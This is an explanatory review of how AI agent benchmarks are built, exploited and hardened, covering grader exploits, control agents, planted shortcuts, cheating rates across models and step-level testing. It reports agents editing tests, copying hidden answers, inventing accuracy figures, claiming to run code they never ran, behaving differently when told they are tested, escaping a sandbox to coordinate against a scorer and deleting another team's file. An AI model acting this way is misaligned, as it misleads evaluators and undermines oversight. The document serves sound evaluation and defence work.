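| WebArena | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Under 10% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Under 10% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Not tried |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Not tried |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Not tried |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Not tried |
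| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Not tried |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Not tried |

Wang, Li and colleagues ran all three rounds on only the four benchmarks that had responded best to the first, so the figure of under 10% applies to benchmarks that were already fairly well designed.

In their view, the most important factor was whether the grader's evidence came from a separate process, user account or container that the agent couldn't alter. SWE-bench Pro's repaired harness closed off the network, made the working files read-only and moved the reading of test results outside the container. The remaining exploits worked only on some of its Python projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the patch mainly blocked files by name, and BenchJack got the same effect with differently named files. A patch to Terminal-Bench wrapped the test output in a secret random code to prevent forgery. That protected the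 output on its way to the grader, but the agent still controlled the program that produced it.

Keeping the agent away from the grader prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop the agent from finding the answers elsewhere. The patch to MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's container, and the exploit still recovered them from public data.

A patch can prevent exploits by making tasks impossible to pass. One patch to OSWorld automatically gives zero on tasks where the expected answer comes from the machine that the agent controls, so even honest agents fail them. The repair loop stops when BenchJack finds no more exploits, so developers need a separate check that correct work still passes.

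### Control agents and other routine checks

The simplest such check is a reference solver, a program that carries out a known correct solution for each task. If the grader rejects that solution, either the task or the grader is broken. Zhu and colleagues found that four of the ten benchmarks they examined had no solver that covered every task.

A reference solver can pass a task that no agent could solve by following the instructions, because the solver doesn't have to read them. In the ScienceAgentBench task that named the wrong data file, the grader compared the agent's output with the reference solution's, so the reference solution was bound to pass. A reference solver also tries only one correct solution, so it can't show whether the grader rejects others.

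A do-nothing agent tests for the opposite error. It should score zero, and Wang, Li and colleagues recommend running one on every task and treating any pass as a flaw. This requires almost no resources, yet nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined reported no score for any trivial agent. An agent that outputs every possible answer is a useful second control because it can score higher. On τ-bench's retail tasks, it scored 9.6%, compared with 6% for the do-nothing agent.

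In tasks like the refund test, a correct agent leaves the database unchanged, just as an idle agent does. The grader therefore needs evidence that an idle agent can't supply, such as a message telling the customer that the fare is non-refundable. OSWorld has tasks that the agent should declare impossible. The first repair to these tasks required the agent to do something before giving up but not to give a reason, so pointless actions were enough.

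The two control agents partly estimate the grader's error rates, a and b, from the previous section. The do-nothing agent's passes show how often the grader accepts one kind of failure (part of a), and the reference solver's failures show how often it rejects one kind of success (part of b). Real agents succeed and fail in many other ways, so these estimates are useful for finding faults but not for correcting a score.

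Developers should also check that the agent can't reach the answers. The obvious step is to store them where the agent has no read permission. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) suggests adding canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest agent would have no reason to look. If a canary appears in the agent's work, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and the evaluator can discard the score. This method doesn't detect an agent that reads the answers and repeats only those, because no canary would appear in its work.

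Each task must also start from a clean state. Suppose one agent wrongly pays the refund and the harness doesn't reset the database. The next agent correctly declines, but the grader fails it because the earlier payment is still there. Zhu and colleagues found this risk in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, where the harness neither reset the database between runs nor protected it from changes. In KernelBench, the correct results stayed in the graphics processor's memory, where the program under test could read them.

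Finally, developers can instruct an agent to break the benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose setting a budget, for example $10,000, and treating the benchmark as secure for practical purposes if the agent fails within that budget. If solving the tasks honestly costs less than that, honest work is probably the easier way to get a high score. They are mainly concerned with security benchmarks, where the usual advice to trust the agent makes little sense. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software may find them in the benchmark first, and finding a way out of an ordinary container may be easier than finding a subtle flaw in a well-tested program. Developers have to repeat the test as agents improve.

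### What audits miss

A clean audit means that the auditor found no problems, and that depends on which problems the auditor looked for. Zhu and colleagues passed SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld on their check for implementation vulnerabilities, and described the first two as having a secure evaluation process. They also passed WebArena on keeping answers away from the agent. BenchJack later broke all four, partly by reading the answers in WebArena's case. The checklist's questions were reasonable, but the people using it were not trying to attack the code.

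Attackers also improve with practice. In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that an earlier audit by the BenchJack team had reached 73% on OSWorld. The May paper reported 100%.

Terminal-Bench 2 provides an estimate of how many ordinary defects an automated audit misses. Its maintainers had fixed 21 issues without seeing the results from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, whose automated auditor found 14 of them exactly and another three in part. The auditor missed the other four even though it had access to transcripts. The number of issues that both the auditor and the maintainers missed is unknown.

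Across eight benchmarks, the auditor working from code alone found on average about half of the major issues that it found with both code and transcripts. Some problems, such as a part of the environment that fails silently, appear only when the software runs. The auditor noticed a few other problems, namely unclear task descriptions and leaks in the test files, mostly when it worked from the code alone.

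### From a flaw to a published score

Suppose that an audit shows that any agent could pass every task on a benchmark by exploiting one flaw, and that a company has reported a score of 60%. It is tempting to conclude that the score is worthless. But write q for the share of runs in which the agent used the flaw, and c for its success rate on the rest. If the grader makes no other errors, the score is

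s = q + (1 − q)c.

With s = 0.60, the agent may have solved 60% of the tasks without ever using the flaw, or it may have used the flaw in 60% of its runs and solved nothing. The code shows that q could be above zero but not how large it was, because that depends on what the agent did.

Wang, Li and colleagues say that they have not shown that leading models use these exploits in normal test runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack had the benchmark's code and as many attempts as it needed, while an agent under test usually has a task to do and may never see the grader. But agents do sometimes exploit flaws without being told to, so q can't be assumed to be zero. Estimating it for a particular score requires looking at the transcripts.

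Test code supports a stronger conclusion when it contains faults that affect scores even if the agent doesn't try to exploit them. A wrong answer key fails honest agents, and KernelBench's narrow inputs passed faulty programs whose author may not have known they were faulty. An evaluator can repair the grader and mark the old work again, as Zhu and colleagues did, to get a corrected score without knowing anything about the agent's behaviour.

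## What changes when the agent can see the test code?

An agent can exploit a flaw in the grader only if it finds the flaw, whether by reading code, by trial and error or by luck. The share of runs in which the agent exploits the flaw (q in the last section's formula) therefore depends partly on what the designer lets it see. Researchers can test this by giving the same agent different files and counting how often it cheats.

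In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 was reward hacking in METR's own evaluations. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted one of METR's tasks and some scenarios from Palisade Research to test five models of that period. o3 cheated the most, often after being told not to. Results like these show that models differ, but to measure the effect of seeing the test code, researchers have to keep the model and the tasks the same. Comparing tasks where the scoring code happens to be visible with tasks where it isn't is a weak test, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty, length, or whether the score has an upper limit.

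### Reading the tests and editing them

On the evidence so far, being able to read a test file matters less than being able to change it. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect cheating in code generation, an agent had to make the script test.py report that every test passed. The agent took a shortcut in 19.5% of runs (593 of 3,040) when it could edit test.py, and in 0.9% (37 of 4,000) when the file was read-only and the prompt was neutral.

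Of the 593 shortcuts, 570 were edits to the tests. The other 23 hard-coded the answers or got around the tests in a similar way. Those 23 make up 0.8% of the runs, about the same as the rate with read-only tests, so nearly all the extra cheating came from write access. This comparison is rough because the two conditions used different problems.

An agent that can read the tests but not edit them can still write a program that only returns the expected answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, guards against this by withholding a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A hard-coded program passes the visible cases and should fail the withheld ones, so withholding tests corrects the score. But a genuine attempt with a bug can produce the same pattern, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this pattern alone is not evidence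 of reward hacking.

An agent that is trying to cheat can sometimes pass tests even when it can't see their code. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models from early 2026 to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them, and gave them no access to the graders' source code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how often they could do it, and is only weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat without that instruction.

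Agents can also learn about a grader from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A designer who hides the grader but gives agents a shared record of past submissions may still reveal the grader's weaknesses.

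### Shortcuts in ordinary-looking tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but the working folders also held files that made shortcuts possible, much as in common public benchmarks. A grader outside the agent's reach checked the results against hidden data. Fixed rules were used to search the log of commands and file accesses for cheating, so a run could be marked as both correct and cheating.

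In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. o3 listed the files in the task folder, found one that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never loaded the trained model, so it submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

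Each task also had a harder version, which offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, including these eight:

| Model | Runs with cheating, standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
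| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Chance could explain the increases for the two Claude models, but it could not plausibly explain the pattern across all 13 models. The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model but differ in their later training. For R1-Zero, that training was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Thaman considers the gap between the two models strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, but notes that the rest of their later training also differed.

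Thaman then hardened the environments with changes that included stricter checks, protected grading files and fewer readable files. The rate of cheating across all models and tasks fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. When Thaman tested the changes separately, reducing file access lowered cheating by 37% and strengthening the grading lowered it by 42%.

Hiding the grading criteria may also encourage cheating. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses data the agent never sees. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't confirm that honest work has succeeded. Longer chains are also harder, but length probably isn't the whole explanation, because cheating levelled off at six and seven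 steps.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can count cheating runs by having a person or a language model judge the transcripts, but judges make errors, and these matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose that 1% of runs involve cheating, and that a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. The judge will report a cheating rate of about 5.9% (0.009 + 0.0495), and most of the flagged runs will be honest.

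*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced a way around this, first for text-based games. The designer plants a shortcut, and software records whether the agent uses it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same for 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called admin, where the agent could find them. File watchers logged every read or write of those files, and the harness collected the log after the run, so nobody had to interpret the agent's reasoning.

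The log shows that the agent opened a file, but not why. A command that searches every file in the working folder would open the planted files too. The folder's README only explains what the files are for, though Roth and colleagues describe it as indicating that the agent shouldn't explore the folder. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the work without them, so calling that a hack seems harsh.

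The method can also miss cheating because it records only the planted shortcuts. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, and they are right to do so if every access to the folder counts as cheating.

Five models each ran once per task under five prompts. The first contained no warning, and the others ranged from a vague request to avoid unintended solutions to an order not to read the folder.

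| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read admin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

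The vague warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by 12 points, but each task was run only once, so a change of that size could be chance. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic of the five prompts, because a designer who knew about a particular leak would presumably fix it. The precise orders worked much better but not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the order forbade reading the files but not running them.

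How often a model cheats on planted files is a poor guide to how often it cheats in other ways. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench. The models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, but on 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench. ImpossibleBench gives agents tests that contradict the task description, so any agent that passes must have departed from the description, and evaluators can identify cheating from the outcome alone. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on the planted files and the least on ImpossibleBench.

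Newer models may recognise a planted shortcut as a trap. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same statement only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited real flaws in an ordinary Terminal-Bench 4 task. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of taking planted shortcuts could partly reflect a model's skill at recognising that they are planted.

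### When the agent has to discover the rules

A designer can also hide the rules and score the agent on working them out. In ORACLE, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, a model experiments with a hidden cipher, circuit or algorithm. Other tasks use mechanical systems, puzzles and opponents that play a game by a fixed strategy. The score is usually the share of correct predictions on new inputs. For the games, it is the model's result divided by that of the best possible strategy.

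Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in 2025. With ten turns to explore, o3 came first in five of the six task types. Its accuracy was above 70% on most of the easy environments and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The models' common weakness was planning. They didn't choose inputs that would efficiently distinguish between hypotheses. Current models are much stronger. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists two scores, 99.9% from OpenAI and 63% from the people who measure the benchmark.

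ORACLE measures how well a model designs experiments and infers a rule from them. Finding the hidden rule is the task, so a low score is not evidence about the model's honesty. But the same ability would help an agent infer how a hidden grader works from the feedback it gets, so hiding test code may offer less protection as models improve at this.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates.

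| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order at the top means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more informative than any comparison with o3's rates from Thaman's benchmark, because both Claude models were measured on the same test.

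Gray Swan also counts behavior that doesn't involve tricking a grader. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a large file another team was still using. An agent could do that without knowing anything about the test code, so the overall rate can't show how the newest models respond to a visible grader.

Other tests give less reassuring results. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). On peralice's unfinished benchmark of planted shortcuts, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, although Gray Swan's test puts both at 4.1%.

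### What a designer should state

Anyone publishing a score should state which test files the agent could read and which it could edit, since the rates in *hacktrace* differ about twentyfold between editable and read-only tests. They should also state whether the agent could run the grader, how many times, and what feedback it received. They should quote any warning exactly, because a single sentence halved the rates for most models in the study by Roth and colleagues. If several agents shared messages or past submissions, they should report that too.

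Statements about an agent's access should cover what it could actually reach, which may be more than the designer intended. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

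Letting an agent see the tests is realistic when a person doing the same job could see them. A programmer who joins a software project can normally read and run its existing tests, and sometimes has good reason to change them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared how agents extended a project over a series of requests when they could and couldn't see the tests for earlier requests. The tests for the current request were always hidden. Seeing the earlier tests helped agents avoid breaking features that already worked, but it also showed them names and conventions that the next request's tests relied on. A programmer on a real project would see these too, so hiding the old tests can make the job artificially hard.

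Showing the agent the reference solution, or the tests that will grade its new work, is much less realistic. An airline clerk knows the refund policy but doesn't normally see the script an auditor will use to check the bookings. Showing an agent that script makes sense if the designer wants to measure its willingness to cheat. The designer should then report the cheating rate separately from the success rate, as Thaman does, and also run the same tasks with the script hidden for comparison.

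## How do test frameworks examine an agent's steps and components?

When an agent fails a test, the score alone doesn't show what needs fixing. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) is a guide to building agent tests for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its worked example is a laboratory task in which the agent fits curves to the spectra of graphene. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, the open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its runs. Eleven of those runs produced no results file, and the other two produced a bad fit. Both kinds of failure received the same score, so a developer who saw only the score might have spent weeks trying to improve the model's curve fitting.

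Testers can find such faults more directly by testing parts of the agent separately. They write assertions, which are statements that the test software checks, and the test fails if any of them is false. The refund test from the first section, where the customer's fare is non-refundable, could have assertions at four layers.

| Layer | Set-up | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Call the booking tool directly, without a model | The tool returns the fare as non-refundable |
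| One decision | Give the model the policy, the customer's request and the booking tool's result | The model's next step is not a call to the payment tool |
| Sequence of steps | Run the whole agent and search the transcript | The agent looked up this booking before replying and never called the payment tool |
| Final outcome | Run the whole agent, then inspect the database and the last message | The database holds no refund, and the message tells the customer that the fare is non-refundable |

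The original grader compared databases and passed all four agents. The sequence assertion passes only the agent that declined properly. It fails the silent agent and the one that made a false promise because neither looked up the booking, and it fails the fourth because that agent tried to pay. But an agent that looked up the booking and then promised the money anyway would also pass, so the test still needs the check on the final message.

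The single-decision test takes one model call, so a tester can repeat it hundreds of times. Its weakness is that the tester writes the situation in which the agent makes the decision. An agent that never looks up bookings could do well on this test but fail every real customer, because it would never reach that decision on its own.

### Structural testing

Software engineers distinguish functional tests, which treat a program as a black box, from structural tests, which check its internal parts and how they work together. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) adapted structural testing to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services.

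Their method starts by saving a detailed record, called a trace, of every turn of a conversation (one user message and the agent's reply), using a common standard called OpenTelemetry. Each model call, tool call or use of memory within the turn gets its own entry, called a span, with start and end times and details such as the tool's inputs. A conversation number links the traces into a transcript that a program can search.

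The next step is to remove some of the randomness. A real model may choose a different tool each time, so a developer might have to rerun a conversation many times before reaching the situation they want to test. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock, a piece of code that accepts the same requests but returns answers the tester has scripted. A mock responds instantly and has no cost per token. Testers can also mock tools, for instance to simulate a database without setting one up.

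In the refund test, a mock model could order the forbidden refund every time, and the tester could check that the payment tool rejects it. A good model might make that mistake once in a thousand runs, far too rarely to test the safeguard. This setup doesn't test the model's own judgement, because the mock replaces the model. To test that, the tester would keep the real model and mock the booking tool instead, perhaps to return an unusual type of fare.

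Finally, the tester writes assertions about the trace. In one of BMW's tests, a customer gives a new phone number and asks the agent to update his data. The test asserts that the agent called the tool for retrieving customer data, and then that it called the update tool with the right customer number and the new phone number. The test doesn't check the wording of the reply, so to run it in German or Chinese, the tester only has to translate the customer's message.

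A test can also switch from a mock to a real model partway through. In another BMW test, scripted responses cover a greeting and a scan of the car, which finds nothing wrong. The customer then asks for winter tyres, and the real model takes over. The assertions check that the model lists the available appointments and books one with "install winter tires" as the reason.

Kohl and colleagues arrange these tests in a pyramid, a long-standing idea in software engineering. The base has many tests of single components that take few resources to run, the middle layer tests how components interact, and the top has a few resource-intensive tests of the complete agent. Each layer runs only if the one below it has passed. The developers run the pyramid whenever they change a prompt, a model or some data, and a failed assertion stops the release.

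The first of their two case studies is the driver assistant from the examples above, a proof of concept whose tests covered 96% of the agent's code. This percentage is calculated from the 136 statements in the software around the model and the branches between them. It doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior was tested, because the model can behave in many different ways while the same code runs.

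The second is an agent that helps engineers find the causes of faults in cloud services. One test checks that it reads the system's architecture before its logs, since different services produce similar error messages. Another mocks the tools' results to simulate a known fault, such as a deleted network rule, and checks that the agent identifies it. The team therefore doesn't have to break a real system to run the test.

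Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis, easier automation and potentially lower costs, but they measured none of these and say a large comparison is still needed. The case studies show that the method is workable, but it is unknown whether it finds more faults per hour of effort than testing the whole agent.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides a better-measured example of a faulty component, using 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench. Some agents had safeguards, called gates, that could check the evidence before a change to the database, send a rejected change back for correction, or hand the case to a human. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations, and adding gates did not reduce this significantly. In the conversations Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they read a summary that omitted the order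 status and the customer's authentication. Testing the gate with a single valid request might have exposed the problem before Im ran the conversations.

### Scoring the process

An assertion about a tool call is easy to program, but checking whether an agent researched a question properly is harder because the evidence is spread over a long transcript. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a checklist of yes-or-no questions about how the agent worked. A language model answers the questions after reading the whole transcript, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The compliance score is the percentage of questions answered "yes". In a weighted version, skipping a high-risk step lowers the score more than skipping a minor one.

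One of their tasks concerns a Formula 1 race in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone because he knew what he was doing. The agent must find the next race and add up the points scored there by drivers older than 28, which come to 46. The checklist has 12 questions, such as whether the agent searched for the season's calendar, whether it named the correct five drivers, and whether it used a code tool to add up the points.

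GPT-4.1 got the right answer and met every item but the last, because it added the numbers without the tool. Its weighted score was 84. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97, the highest of the three models, but picked the wrong drivers and got the wrong answer. o3-mini scored 25. It never checked the calendar, made up the next race and reported running code that it had not run.

Gritta and colleagues tested the models on five new tasks like this one and on 15 from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions.

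| Model | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct answers, new tasks | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct answers, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 3 of 5 | 70.2 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 44.3 | 6 of 15 |

On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini followed the recommended process much less closely than GPT-4.1-mini but got one more answer right. There were too few tasks to rank the models by accuracy, and all of them are now old. But the gap in compliance is large, and a user of a medical or legal research agent would want to know about it. The automated judge agreed with human annotators on 94% to 99% of the checklist questions.

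*Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025), from IBM, proposed a benchmark that tests programs for analysing agent logs, rather than the agents themselves. Each item is the log of an agent's attempt at a task, and the program has to reconstruct what the agent did and list everything that went wrong. The benchmark compares its output with a correct analysis prepared by people.

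The first version has 30 logs from a deliberately simple agent, a calculator that splits an expression into parts and works on them separately. The calculator got 21 of the 30 right, but only seven runs were free of problems, so two-thirds of the successful runs had a problem at some step. In one, the calculator correctly computed (43 − 3) / 5 = 8, and its checking module then rejected the result, but the final answer was still right.

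In a test on a toy calculator, IBM's log analyser, TAMAS, produced a summary that matched the correct one for 60% of the logs. It couldn't detect cases where the checking module had rejected correct work, and it returned empty reports when the original input contained a syntax error. The result is not encouraging, though it is from 2025 and covers a single tool. Automatic analysis of an agent's steps needs to be tested before people rely on it.

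### Keeping task, scaffold, model and grader apart

A developer testing one agent can build checks around its particular tools, but someone comparing many agents needs to be able to change one part of the test while keeping the rest the same.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the inputs and target answers, the solver, which can be a complete agent, attempts the task, and the scorer grades the result. The tester chooses the model separately when starting a run. Inspect logs the messages, tool calls and scores for each item, and a tester can apply a new scorer to a saved log without running the agent again.

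Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) similarly separates the agent's scaffold from the benchmark. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold only has to provide one function that takes a task's input and returns responses. It can run in its own environment, apart from the benchmark's software. Each benchmark supplies its task data and scoring procedure in a standard form, and a shared software layer lets the same scaffold call models from different companies. HAL logs every model call, along with the tokens used and the cost.

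Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the patterns are of more interest than the scores:

- Spending more didn't reliably buy accuracy. The most expensive run was also the most accurate on only one of the nine benchmarks.
- More reasoning often didn't help. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy.
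- Scaffolds built for a benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.
- The best scaffold depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct.

Because of the last finding, a scaffold's effect can only be measured with the model held fixed. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the importance of scaffolds with two web agents that differed in accuracy by two percentage points but cost $171 and $1,577 to test. One ran GPT-5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the difference in cost may be due to the models. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, cited in the Hugging Face guide, compared scaffolds on the same model. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*, replacing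 the Codex scaffold with one called Terminus-2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap shrank when agents had more time per task, so the audit attributes it more to time limits than to ability.

Separating the parts only helps if the software connecting them works. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard using their published files. On HAL's airline tasks, the general-purpose agent was 13 points behind a specialised scaffold on the tasks that involve the database. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so about half of its runs went ungraded and were recorded as failures. When Liu graded those runs by the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. The two comparisons above concern other benchmarks, but a reader could easily have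 taken the airline result as more evidence of the same pattern.

Liu also found that one cost column counted some model calls twice, and did so more for some agents than for others, which makes HAL's cost comparisons less certain. The saved transcripts also recorded some of the grader's actions as the agent's, so a test that searched them for forbidden tool calls could have flagged the agent for calls the grader made. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors in their leaderboard within five weeks.

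Re-grading saved logs can also introduce errors. In one case in Liu's audit, a newer grader misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the fraction of runs that received a grade and label every recorded action with its source. Both take little effort, and publishing the fraction would have exposed the airline problem immediately.

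### Rubrics and diagnostic output

A grader that looks at several aspects of a run needs a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for applying them. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) classifies criteria along four axes: what the grader looks at (evaluation surface), how it checks (verification mechanism), how the result affects the score (scoring semantics) and where the criterion came from (criterion origin). Three possible criteria for the refund test differ on all four axes.

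| Criterion | What the grader looks at | How it checks | Effect on the score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never calls the payment tool | Tool calls | A program searches the transcript | One breach fails the run | The airline's refund policy |
| The customer learns that the fare is non-refundable | Final message | A language model answers yes or no | Required for a pass | The task's author |
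| The agent is considerate | Whole conversation | A language model rates it from 1 to 5 | Reported separately | Customer-service staff |

Writing the criteria out this way makes some mistakes easier to spot. For example, averaging all three would let a high score for charm offset an attempted payment. Steunebrink also recommends testing model graders against human judges in a pilot and checking the rubric with control submissions, which are similar to the control agents described earlier.

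Results can depend heavily on the checking method. In Im's study, two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed that 11 contained a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a booking that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. A language model that judged each conversation as a whole passed 10 or 11 of these 11, even when it had the policy or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

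The weaker judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own grader on only 56.2% of conversations. Many of the forbidden changes presumably happened in conversations that ended politely, as in Im's main example. The judge in the study by Gritta and colleagues did much better when checked against human annotators, and it answered a narrow factual question each time. Narrow questions may plausibly be part of the reason, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

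Steunebrink argues that a benchmark should produce diagnostic output as well as an average score. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) is an example. It tests whether an AI system can build a customer-service agent and update it as business rules change. Fixed assertions about the environment and the agent's actions determine whether the agent handled a customer's request correctly. A separate model judge then looks for the cause of any failure and must support its findings with quotations.

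The diagnosis includes four percentages. Rule recall is the share of the necessary rules that the agent has, and rule precision is the share of its rules that are current rather than outdated or planted to mislead. Customer recall is the share of decisive details that the agent obtained from the customer, and customer precision is the share of its questions that asked for such a detail. These percentages help distinguish failures that need different repairs. In the refund test, an agent that fails because it pays under last year's policy would lose marks on rule recall and rule precision, while one that fails because it never asks for the booking number, despite having the right policy, would lose marks on customer recall.

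### Valid routes that the designer did not foresee

Any check on an agent's steps could penalise the agent for solving the task in a good way that the designer hadn't thought of. This is why Anthropic advises against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order.

Moshkovich and colleagues ran IBM's calculator agent five times on each of 50 inputs. To measure how much its route varied, they counted the changes needed to turn one run's sequence of steps into another's. On purely numerical expressions, accuracy didn't vary between repeats, but the routes varied widely, and the number of model calls had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 45%. A grader that compared each run with one reference route would have failed many runs that were just as accurate as the others.

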